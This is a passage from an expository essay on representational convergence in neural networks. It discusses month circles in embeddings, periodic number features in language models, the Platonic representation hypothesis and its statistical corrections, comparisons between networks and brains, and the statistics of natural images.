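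The second step expands the cosine of a sum. The sine terms cancel because the association is the same for a given interval forwards or backwards. The bracket is the same number for every month, so the cosine is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue. The same calculation works for the sine, with the same eigenvalue, and for waves with more cycles per year.

| Cycles per year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
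|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue in the example | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The wave with zero cycles gives every month the same value, so subtracting the months' average embedding removes it. The largest remaining eigenvalue belongs to the sine and cosine with one cycle per year. The two leading coordinates of month $j$ are therefore proportional to $\cos(30°j)$ and $\sin(30°j)$, which places the months in calendar order at twelve equally spaced points on a circle.

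The waves follow from the symmetry alone, but the associations determine which waves have the largest eigenvalues. If quarterly reports made months three, six and nine months apart the most closely associated, the waves with four cycles per year would lead, and January, April, July and October would all map to the same point. Very different tables of associations share the same eigenvectors, which looks a little like universality in physics, but proving it requires only some trigonometry and no coarse-graining.

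The same theorem explains why the principal components of photographs are close to gratings, since the statistics of photographs change little from one position in the image to another. The circle of months therefore corresponds to a grating rather than an edge detector. Pairwise statistics are enough to explain the circle, so the data explanation accounts for it more easily than for Gabor-like filters.

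Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted curve with embeddings from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and with activity inside Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. All three showed the circle. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the coordinates but typically not their absolute scale. Karkada and colleagues left "May" out when fitting the axes for the Wikipedia embeddings because its use as a verb distorts its position. In Gemma, the distortion faded from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month.

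Historical years don't wrap around as months do, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. The Wikipedia embeddings follow that curve except for kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that they break the symmetry in the text statistics. One would expect such local distortions if the text statistics shape the embeddings directly.

### Erasing the associations between months

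In another experiment, Karkada and colleagues set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred independently of one another. They then recomputed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

The paper describes the experiment as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but the experiment changed only the matrix of associations, not the text. Deleting the sentences would also remove the other words in them. The experiment also used word embeddings, so it doesn't show that a large language model would still arrange the months in a circle after training on an edited corpus.

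Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The time of year $t$ acts as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects how often many words appear. In their model, each word $i$ has a favourite season $t_i$ and occurs at time $t$ with probability

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\bigl[1+g(t-t_i)\bigr],$$

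where $g$ is largest at zero. If words occur independently of each other once the date is fixed, averaging over the year gives associations that depend only on the interval between the words' seasons. The translation symmetry then holds for all seasonal words, including the months.

The equation for an eigenvector shows why the months keep their places:

$$v_i=\frac1\lambda\sum_j M_{ij}\,v_j .$$

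January's coordinate is a weighted sum over all the words associated with it, and only twelve of the terms come from months. Erasing the 144 matrix entries for pairs of months, none of them larger than 2, can shift an eigenvalue by at most 24, regardless of vocabulary size. In the model, the gaps between eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so with enough of these words the erasure barely changes the leading eigenvectors.

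Karkada and colleagues tested this by computing embeddings for just the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without any association between months. The circle reappeared, but when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

The associations between months are thus irrelevant in a limited sense because, according to the theory, other words carry the same information about the calendar. A renormalization explanation would require coarse-graining to preserve the circle by shrinking the difference between the original and edited statistics. Here nothing is coarse-grained, and the number words show that the circle disappears once the redundant information is gone too.

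### Fourier spikes and separable remainders

Numbers offer a harder test, because models can agree about them in two quite different ways. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied the embeddings $e(n)$ of the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Meta's Llama 3 models. A Fourier transform along the sequence of numbers gave them the power at each period $T$:

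$$p(T)=\frac{1}{1000}\left(\Big\|\sum_{n}e(n)\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\|^2+\Big\|\sum_{n}e(n)\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\|^2\right).$$

A Fourier spike at period $T$ means that $p(T)$ is well above the power at neighbouring frequencies. Every pretrained model that Fu and colleagues examined had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, including transformers, newer alternatives to them, and older word embeddings. Counts of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes. People probably write round numbers more often, which would be enough to give the counts a period of 10.

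Fu and colleagues call this agreement in periods spectral convergence. They reserve the term geometric convergence for embeddings in which a linear classifier can tell what remainder a number leaves when divided by $T$. For $T=10$ the remainder is the last digit. They score the classifier by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{a-1/T}{1-1/T},$$

where $a$ is its accuracy on numbers it did not see in training. Guessing gives 0% and perfect classification gives 100%, whatever the value of $T$. For last digits, a kappa of 85.4% corresponds to an accuracy of 86.9%.

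Fu and colleagues proved that geometric convergence requires power at period $T$ or its overtones, but that no amount of such power guarantees it. The power depends only on how far apart the group averages are. If the power is zero, the averages coincide and a linear classifier can do no better than chance. But telling the groups apart also depends on how widely the numbers within each group scatter.

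Their counterexample uses an embedding with a single dimension:

$$e(n)=A\,(n\bmod 10)+B\,\lfloor n/10\rfloor ,$$

where $\lfloor n/10\rfloor$ is the number without its last digit. Take $A=5$. With $B=0.03$, the numbers that end in 7 lie between 35 and 37.97, and those that end in 8 start at 40, so a classifier can read every last digit. With $B=50$, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 lie at 35, 85 and 135, with all the other digits in between. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, so it gets at most 10.9% of the numbers right. The group averages are still 5 apart, and the power at period 10 and its overtones is exactly the same as before.

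The total sensitivity of a first layer had a similar problem, because it stays the same when one replaces oriented filters with plaids. Both measures add up power over many dimensions and discard how the dimensions are arranged.

### What the models learn from the text

To find out what geometric convergence depends on, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They kept the architecture and training method fixed and removed one kind of information about numbers at a time.

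| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Context limited to 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between contexts | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled by frequency | chance |

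In the swapped condition, Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each document with numbers from elsewhere in the corpus, kept in their original order. This preserved the relationships between neighbouring numbers but removed their connection to the surrounding words. In the resampled condition, they replaced each number with a random one, drawn according to how often it occurs in the whole corpus, which preserved the numbers' frequencies but removed their connection to both the words and each other.

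The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 survived in every condition, including the last, so token frequencies are enough to produce spectral convergence. Geometric convergence needs information about which words and which other numbers each number occurs with. Neither source alone accounts for the full score. The model reaches 45.0% when only one number is visible at a time and it can use only the words, and 28.8% on the swapped text, where it can use only the other numbers.

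As in Ingrosso and Goldt's control with Gaussian images, the simpler statistic was enough to produce waves, but a more specific kind of feature depended on the structure that the control removed.

The difference may affect what a model can do. When Fu and colleagues trained the models further on addition with six-digit and nine-digit numbers, the model from the unchanged text learned much faster than the one from the resampled text. But resampling also removed everything else the model might have learned about numbers from the text, so the difference in how separable the last digits are may not explain why it learned more slowly.

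### Architecture and optimizer

Fu and colleagues then kept the text fixed and varied the network and the optimizer. The optimizers included Muon and AdamW. The networks included Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which are recurrent networks that update a memory as they read each token. They also included the LSTM, an older recurrent design with a more complicated, nonlinear update.

| Network | Kappa for the last digit with Muon (%) | With AdamW (%) |
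|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | near chance |

The transformer and the two newer recurrent networks had nearly identical spectra under both optimizers. But switching optimizers changed the transformer's score by 13 points and moved Mamba-2's score in the opposite direction. The score therefore depends on the combination of network and optimizer, which would be hard to explain if both were irrelevant details.

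The LSTM had even more power at period 10 than the transformer, but the last digit could not be recovered from its embeddings. As in the counterexample with $B=50$, scatter within the groups obscured the differences between them. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the architecture rather than a lack of capacity, because an LSTM with four layers did no better or worse than one with twelve. This is weak evidence because testing a smaller network doesn't show how a larger one would perform.

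Their next experiment is more convincing. They added residual connections to the LSTM, which pass a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. Kappa rose from chance to 85% for telling odd numbers from even ones and to 39% for last digits. The transformer still did better on last digits, so residual connections explain only part of the difference. Even so, a modest change in wiring, with the same text, made the networks agree where they had previously differed.

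### When addition forces a shared solution

In models that Fu and colleagues trained only on addition, the random seed mattered when each number was a single token, but not when longer numbers were split into several tokens. For numbers of up to nine digits, the tokenizer split each number into tokens of up to three digits, and both optimizers led to nearly perfect separation of remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When all the numbers and sums were below 1,000, so that each was a single token, the periods varied with optimizer and seed, and kappa stayed near chance. With AdamW, the network from one seed first memorized its training sums and later learned to add new pairs, while the network from the other seed never learned to add new pairs. Because there were only two seeds, the experiment can't establish how often the outcome varies.

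Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to carrying. If the last three-digit blocks of two long numbers are 700 and 800, the last block of the sum is 500, with 1 carried over. The network must therefore compute a remainder after division by 1,000, which is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. Sums below 1,000 require no carrying between blocks, so a network can solve the task without representing remainders. A further experiment, on six-digit addition, supports this account. Features with the usual periods appeared when the tokenizer split numbers into three-digit blocks, but not when it made most numbers single tokens.

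The number base also matters. Networks that learned addition in base 15 separated numbers by their remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, but base 16 gave only arbitrary periods and chance scores. Fu and colleagues note that 10 and 15 are products of two different primes, so a network can split the problem into two smaller independent ones, while 16 is a power of 2. This may be right, but it isn't obvious why the network failed to represent even parity, which the last digit in base 16 still determines.

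These results fit the shared-constraints explanation, which predicts agreement across seeds only if the task has few good solutions. Under a renormalization explanation, the seed would usually be irrelevant. Its defenders could reply that single-token addition has several fixed points and that the seed selects one, but they would have to identify those fixed points independently.

### Agreement among larger models

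Much larger models agree more closely. Fu and colleagues tested eight pretrained models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, including transformers and recurrent networks. For remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, every kappa was above 98%. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues likewise report in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* that different families of language models develop equivalent sinusoidal representations of numbers, which are interchangeable in many experimental setups.

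This is the best evidence here for the renormalization view, because the differences between small networks might shrink as models grow. But kappa cannot exceed 100%, so scores near that limit will be similar whatever their cause. Fu and colleagues also didn't train models of that size on resampled text or as LSTMs without residual connections. Large models still differ on remainders after division by 3, where most scores are further from 100%. Kappa was 99.8% for Llama-3-8B but 48.5% for the almost equally large Falcon-Mamba-7B. The smaller Mamba-2.8B reached 99.4%, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

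### Whether the models use the circle

Several models may share a geometry without using it in a particular calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, where half a turn from August would also give February.

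Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying internal activity from one prompt into another. Activity from the sum 6 + 8 made the model answer a question about months with "February". Activity from month questions made the model answer sums with the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. The sum appears around layer 18, but they could reliably find a circle for the answer month only from layers 22 to 25. The representation of the sum has periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so the model uses periodic features of numbers even for a task with a natural period of 12.

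The circle may also be less continuous than it looks. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved a representation in equal steps around the ring of weekdays in an early layer of the same model. The model's activity in later layers and its output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. Mentioning a time of day shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. They conclude that the ring consists of seven separate states.

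This is compatible with the text-statistics explanation, in which only words that occur in the text have positions. When Karkada and colleagues treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates filled in the curve between the months.

### What the models' agreement implies

Spectral convergence hardly depends on the network, which makes it look universal, but the raw token frequencies already have the same spectrum. If different networks all get this spectrum from their training text, their convergence needs no further explanation.

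Geometric convergence is more informative about learning, but it depends on the data, architecture and optimizer, details that a renormalization argument would treat as irrelevant. In the terms used earlier, it therefore combines convergence with parallelism. A defender of renormalization could call residual connections a relevant perturbation, but would then have to find a coarse-graining under which their effect grows while the effects of other details shrink.

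Karkada and colleagues provide the stronger support for the shared-constraints explanation, because they derived the circle from a measured property of text and showed which other words could preserve it. Nobody has a comparable derivation for the last digits. Fu and colleagues can identify which kinds of information in the text raise kappa, but they can't calculate from the text how high it will be or predict that an LSTM needs residual connections.

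## Agreement across many trained networks and brains

Number features are only a small part of what a network represents. Other researchers have compared whole layers from dozens of networks with each other and with brains. They usually find more agreement than chance would produce. But the amount depends on how they measure it, and most of the networks were trained on much the same data.

### What each measure ignores

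Suppose researchers show the same images to two networks and record the responses of one layer in each. The layers may have different numbers of units, and the order of the units is arbitrary, so subtracting one set of responses from the other would not measure how similar the layers are.

A common solution is to fit a linear map, which predicts each unit in B from a weighted sum of the units in A. A good fit on new images shows that a simple decoder could get the same information from A as from B, but not that any unit in A resembles a unit in B.

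Kernel methods compare images instead of units. For each network, let $K_{ij}$ be the inner product of its responses to images $i$ and $j$, after subtracting each unit's average. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K^A_{ij}K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(K^B_{ij})^2}} .$$

It equals 1 if the two tables of inner products are proportional. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), an older method from neuroscience, correlates two tables of a similar kind.

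Mutual nearest neighbours keeps even less information. For each image, it lists the $k$ other images most similar to it according to A and according to B, and the score is the average share of images that appear on both lists. The score ignores the distances themselves and everything beyond the $k$ nearest images.

Unit matching, the strictest of these methods, pairs each unit in A with a different unit in B and measures how well the paired units' responses agree.

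Two small examples show how much the results of comparing networks A and B can differ. In the first, A has a vertical and a horizontal filter whose responses are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and B has the two plaid filters made by adding and subtracting A's filters. In the second, B has the same two filters as A, but with nine copies of the first.

| Measure | Oriented filters and plaids | First filter copied nine times |
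|---|---|---|
| Linear map | perfect | perfect |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 1 | can fall below 1 |
| Unit matching | best partners correlate at only 0.71 | both of A's units match, but eight of B's ten have no partner |

Only unit matching can tell oriented filters from plaids. CKA reacts to the copies, although they add no information.

### From convergent learning to the Platonic hypothesis

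In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues asked whether different networks learn the same representations. According to Yamins and Nayebi, some individual features recurred across networks, while other information lay in a subspace that the networks shared but divided among their units differently. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) also describes the one-to-one match between networks as partial.

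The same paper describes evidence that chance events early in training have lasting effects on the weights, though not necessarily on the features. If two copies of a ResNet-50 continue from a shared checkpoint but see ImageNet in different orders, a straight path of low error connects their final weights only if the checkpoint comes at least about 20% of the way through training. For a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, the threshold is 3%.

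Also in 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, a technique called model stitching. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), they found that when a network trained on ImageNet was stitched to one trained on Places-365, a collection of photographs of scenes, the combined network still performed well. They also found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

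The second finding counts against treating each layer as one RG step, because networks would then be most alike in their deepest layers. But it is weak evidence about filters. If the join is a linear map, almost any set of first-layer filters will pass the test, because a linear map can turn the weighted sums computed by enough random filters into the sums that edge detectors would compute.

In the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues extended the claim of universality from features to the circuits that connect them. Huh and colleagues went further with the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposing that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They compared 78 vision models by mutual nearest neighbours and found that models that did better on a set of visual tasks agreed more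 with each other. Language models also agreed more with vision models the better they predicted text.

Their theoretical argument concerns how often things occur together. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, a blog essay, explains it through pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} ,$$

which is zero for independent events and positive for events that tend to coincide. Under suitable conditions, contrastive learning leads to representations whose inner products approximate the PMI, up to a constant. If photographs and captions both record the world without loss, events have the same PMI in both, and networks trained on either should arrive at the same kernel.

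The condition of no loss is hard to meet. Suppose that sleds appear in 10% of scenes, huskies in 10%, and both together in 5%. Their PMI is $\log5\approx1.61$. Another 10% of scenes contain poodles, which appear independently of sleds. If captions use the word "dog" for both breeds, "dog" appears in 20% of captions and together with "sled" in 6%, so the PMI falls to $\log3\approx1.10$. A network that learned from these captions would have a different kernel from one that learned from the photographs.

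The hypothesis attributes the agreement to two shared constraints, which are the statistics that the training sets have in common and an objective that reproduces those statistics.

### Corrections for width, depth and sample size

Some of the reported convergence comes from how similarity is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that CKA rises with layer width even when two networks have nothing in common. For two independent sets of Gaussian noise with $d$ units and $n$ images, the expected CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$, so noise scores about 0.5 with 1,024 units and 1,024 images. Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower baseline of $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours. With ten neighbours and 1,024 images, that is about 0.01.

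Deeper networks also have more chances to produce a high similarity score by accident, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which text goes with which image and repeating the whole search over layers. They set a threshold at the score that only 5% of shuffled versions exceed, then rescaled the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1. For instance, a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes $0.10/0.60\approx0.17$.

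Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with text from Wikipedia. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's performance from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement after the correction. The researchers therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that capable networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

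In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question how local those neighbourhoods are. Ten neighbours among 1,024 images are about 1% of the collection. In such a small set, the nearest image to a photograph of a car may be the only other photograph of a car. The team kept the same 1,024 images as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections, using the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

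| Size of the collection searched | Agreement on ten neighbours | Agreement on the nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour of a car image might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Agreement between two vision models stayed stable as the collection grew, so the larger collection alone did not cause the fall in agreement between vision and language. That agreement also stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. The vision and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

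Other parts of the original result also weakened. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement with vision stops rising for recent, stronger language models, and that it falls if each image has several valid captions. They argue that Gröger and colleagues' two results, the loss of global agreement and the survival of local agreement, reflect the same coarse overlap. That seems right for a collection of 1,024 images. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) describes the convergence found in recent work as real but more often local than global. This leaves open what "local" means in a denser collection.

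Agreement on coarse structure and disagreement on detail are weak evidence for the renormalization explanation by themselves, although they fit the idea that coarse-graining is supposed to remove the differences between systems. The mutual nearest neighbours score rises to 1 for any two networks as $k$ approaches the size of the collection, even if the networks are unrelated, so agreement can increase at coarser scales without a shared structure. Captions can also explain the pattern more simply. They usually mention that a picture shows a car and seldom mention its pose, so a language model has had little chance to learn about poses.

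### Models that share their training data

Penn Engineering's *The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (2024) describes one of the largest surveys, in which Pratik Chaudhari, James Sethna and colleagues trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers. They used many training methods and several kinds of network, including simple fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. During training, the networks' output probabilities followed nearly the same path, which can be described with only three to five dimensions. Chaudhari concluded that details of design, size and training matter less than people think.

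Chaudhari attributes the result to the images and labels, although it sounds like universality in the physicists' sense. Photographs are a tiny subset of all possible images, and people sort objects into broad categories that relatively few features can separate. The survey compared the networks' outputs, and two networks can give the same answers without using the same filters.

Both explanations predict that networks trained on similar data will learn similar features. Surveying more such networks makes the agreement more certain but doesn't help identify its cause.

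*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that today's large models can't be trained on completely independent data. The Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo language models all draw on sources such as Common Crawl (a large archive of web pages), GitHub and Wikipedia. The paper partly addresses the problem by comparing vision models with language models, whose training data overlap little directly. But photographs and text still describe the same world, and under the Platonic hypothesis that shared world is the reason the models agree. The paper also found almost no similarity between untrained networks with the same architectures, so architecture alone can't account for its results.

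Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on datasets that shared anything from none to all of their examples. They used image classifiers, small language models and an autoencoder, and trained ten pairs from different seeds for each image dataset. The similarity between the paired networks' representations, measured by CKA, rose steadily with the overlap in almost all cases, with some exceptions for the autoencoder.

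Even when their training sets shared no examples, both networks in a pair learned from the same collection and the same classes, so the statistics of those sets were nearly identical. Training on disjoint data of this kind therefore can't show whether networks agree despite different statistics. It does show that the particular examples affect what the networks learn. If those examples were irrelevant in the RG sense, CKA should hardly depend on how much the training sets overlap, at least with enough data. Small networks trained on small datasets may be too far from that limit.

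Li and colleagues also kept the images the same and varied how much the two networks' labels overlapped, and CKA again rose with overlap. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit. In the pair with the least overlap, one network learned to classify the shape and the other the digit. In the pair with the most overlap, both learned to classify the combination of shape, digit and colour.

The two experiments are hard to compare. Li and colleagues calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared labels and 0.747 when both increased together. But mutual information reflects how reliably CKA follows the overlap, not how much CKA changes. In the label experiment, the number of classes also grew from 8 or 10 to 800, so the networks may have become more alike because they had the same task or because the task was harder.

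The training objective can matter more than how a network organizes its units. *Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects* (2024) compared models of simple scenes. One model kept a separate slot for each object, while another, trained with a similar contrastive objective, spread the objects across all its units. With more data, the similarity between these two models, measured by RSA, rose to about 0.8. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct the images stayed much less similar to the model with slots, even with more data.

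Images, sound and text share structure, such as power-law spectra and patterns at many scales, and Simon and colleagues think this partly explains why a single training method works on such different datasets. They also argue that different architectures favour similar solutions. For example, when a transformer and a convolutional network are trained as diffusion models, which generate images from random noise, they produce nearly identical images from the same noise. Simon and colleagues expect behaviour that many systems share to depend mainly on what those systems have in common, a principle that supporters of either explanation could accept.

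They also list several mathematical reasons for convergence, one of which involves no learning. In a layer of random features, the inner product between two images is an average over many random units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches the same value in every sufficiently wide network. For two layers of random linear filters on patches of 27 uncorrelated numbers, CKA is about 0.70 with 64 filters per layer and about 0.97 with 1,000. This is universality through averaging, much as in the central limit theorem, and it occurs even though the two layers have no filter in common. High CKA between wide layers therefore doesn't show that the networks learned the same features, or that they learned anything.

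### Agreement with the brain

Neuroscientists often compare networks with brains by fitting a linear map from a network's units to recorded neurons. Yamins and Nayebi review the main findings. Networks that recognize objects better tend to predict neurons in the visual system better, and similar correlations exist for hearing and language. Early layers best predict early visual areas, and later layers best predict later ones. Some studies also find individual units that respond like individual neurons, a closer match than a linear map requires.

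Untrained networks also often predict neurons' responses well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. So part of the match comes from the architecture or from the images themselves, since even random filters preserve much of the information in an image. Only the improvement with training can count as evidence that networks and brains learn similar features.

The choice of measure also affects these comparisons. According to Yamins and Nayebi, Soni and colleagues scored many networks against brain data and found correlations of 0.64 to 0.73 between the scores from linear maps, RSA and CKA. One measure accounts for only about 41% to 53% of the variation in another's scores. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the measures may differ because networks contain extra copies of some features, which affect RSA and CKA but not linear maps, or because electrodes sample some kinds of neuron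 more than others. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Comparisons with brains also have the shared-data problem. A monkey grows up among objects with edges, and the network learns from photographs of such objects. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that it is unclear how strongly a correlation between networks and brains supports convergent evolution, and they try to provide the missing argument mathematically.

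### Why harder tasks might force agreement

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle in 2024. According to this principle, harder tasks have fewer possible solutions for a network of a given size, and those solutions are more similar to each other. On this view, the objective causes the agreement, which makes this another shared-constraints explanation.

To turn the principle into theorems, Yamins and Nayebi define two kinds of alignment. Let $z^A(x)$ and $z^B(x)$ be the weighted sums that a layer in each network computes for an input $x$, before the nonlinearity. The layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one into the other without losing information,

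$$z^B(x)=T\,z^A(x)+a\quad\text{for every }x .$$

They are strongly aligned if each unit in A also has its own partner in B whose response is the same apart from a constant factor. Oriented filters and plaids are weakly but not strongly aligned.

One theorem gives a condition under which weak alignment leads to strong alignment. It applies to networks whose units output zero for negative sums and leave positive ones unchanged, and to a smoothed version of them. Let $d$ be the number of units in the layer, and let $m$ be the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity any network of this design must use to reach a given error. If the two networks are weakly aligned in this layer and in the next one, and the units in use are not redundant, then

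$$\text{share of units that match}\ \ge\ \frac{m}{d} .$$

If the task requires 60 units in a layer of 96, at least $60/96=62.5\%$ of the units match. The share can be higher because the proof shows that every unit the network uses has a match, even if another solution could work without that unit.

The proof relies on the bend in each unit's output where its sum passes zero. Suppose A's two units compute $z_1$ and $z_2$, and B's compute the plaids $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. If $z_2$ stays at 2 while $z_1$ rises from −1 to 1, A's first unit outputs zero until $z_1$ passes zero, then rises. In B, the first sum stays positive and the second stays negative, so B's outputs follow a straight line, and no linear map of them can reproduce the bend in A. If the next layers use these outputs and are weakly aligned, the bends must occur in the same places, so the units must match.

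A second set of theorems extends the argument to earlier layers. If two networks are weakly aligned in a late layer, and the layers before it satisfy a condition called minimality, all those earlier layers are strongly aligned, except for sets of weights with zero volume among all possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. Versions of AlexNet trained from different seeds show a pattern of this kind. Linear maps between them fit well before each nonlinearity, worse after it, and well again after the next layer computes its weighted sums.

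The theorems allow networks to implement the same solution in different ways, and some evidence suggests that recurrent networks do this. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made the networks' activity more similar across seeds but their weights more different.

### Networks with a random first layer

Chowers and Weiss found that deep networks performed almost as well on CIFAR-10 when their first layer kept its random starting weights. Two such networks solve the task about equally well with different first-layer filters, which seems to conflict with the theorems.

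The first theorem still holds because it assumes that two adjacent layers are weakly aligned. The first layers meet this condition automatically, since both networks compute weighted sums of the same 27 numbers in each patch, and with 64 random filters each, a linear map can convert one set of sums into the other. If the second layers were weakly aligned too, then by the theorem the two networks' random filters would have to match. They don't, so the second layers must differ by more than a linear map. Researchers could check this by fitting a linear map between the second layers of two such networks.

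Zippering is the harder case because it starts from a late layer and would force the first layers to match. At least one of its assumptions must therefore fail for networks with random first layers. In these theorems, minimality means roughly that no unit duplicates another, that units don't cancel into a purely linear function, and that each unit contributes a bend of its own. It doesn't require the fewest possible units. Independent random filters will almost always meet these conditions, as long as the images drive each filter across its threshold and the next layer uses its output, so the minimality assumption does not remove the conflict.

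The assumption about the late layer is more likely to fail. Weak alignment there requires the two networks' responses to correspond for every input, which is much stricter than equal accuracy. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate may give different answers for up to 20% of the images. The theorems show that a given function has essentially one implementation without redundant units, but not that a hard task has essentially one good function, which is the claim that would explain why separately trained networks agree.

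Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for networks whose late layers are only approximately aligned, but its guarantee weakens with distance from the output. For the share of units whose match reaches a quality $\theta$ (where 1 is perfect), the lower bound is

$$1-\frac{e^2\,L_1^2L_2^2\cdots}{(1-\theta)^2\,d} ,$$

where $e$ is the error in the late layer and each $L$ limits how much the error can grow over one step back towards the input. Suppose each of five steps can double the error, the first layer has 96 units and $\theta=0.9$. With $e=0.01$, at least 89% of the units match. With $e=0.03$, the guarantee drops to 4%. Nobody has calculated these constants for real networks, but Gabor-like filters are in the first layer, where the error has had the most steps in which to grow.

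Defenders of contravariance could reply that CIFAR-10 is too easy for a deep network. The principle concerns networks of a fixed size, and a harder task or a smaller network might allow fewer solutions. Chowers and Weiss found that freezing the first layer did more harm in shallower networks, which have fewer later layers to compensate for poor filters. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating how many units a task requires by narrowing layers, pruning them and retraining.

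Even so, the difficulty of the task can't be the main reason the first layers in Chowers and Weiss's experiments became similar, because deep networks could do the task without such layers.

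## Scale-invariant images and orientation maps

Most of the networks and brains compared so far received natural images, and large collections of natural images have similar statistics even when their subjects differ. A possible reason, suggested by physicists, is that averaging photographs over blocks of pixels leaves many of their statistics unchanged, as it does for a magnet at its critical point. Physicists have also proposed that a universal constant describes how neurons with different preferred orientations are arranged in the visual cortex. These two cases are the strongest candidates within vision for universality in the physicists' sense.

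### Averaging photographs of a forest

In *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek analysed 70 photographs of woods in New Jersey, 45 with a field of view of 15 degrees and 25 with one of 3 degrees. For a pixel of brightness $I$ they computed the contrast $\phi=\ln(I/I_0)$, choosing $I_0$ so that the contrasts in each picture averaged to zero. They then averaged the contrast over blocks of $N\times N$ pixels, with $N$ between 1 and 32, and divided the averages by their root-mean-square value. The averaging coarse-grains the picture and the division rescales the result, so together they form an RG step.

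The histograms for all six block sizes lay on top of one another, and none was Gaussian. On a logarithmic scale a Gaussian histogram is a parabola, but these had straight sides, so very high and very low contrasts were much more common than in a Gaussian. If the pixels had been independent, averaging the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 block would have made the histogram almost Gaussian, as in the repeated additions described earlier.

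Ruderman and Bialek concluded that the pixels are correlated over very long distances. They measured a power spectrum of

$$S(k)=\frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}},\qquad \eta=0.19\pm0.01,$$

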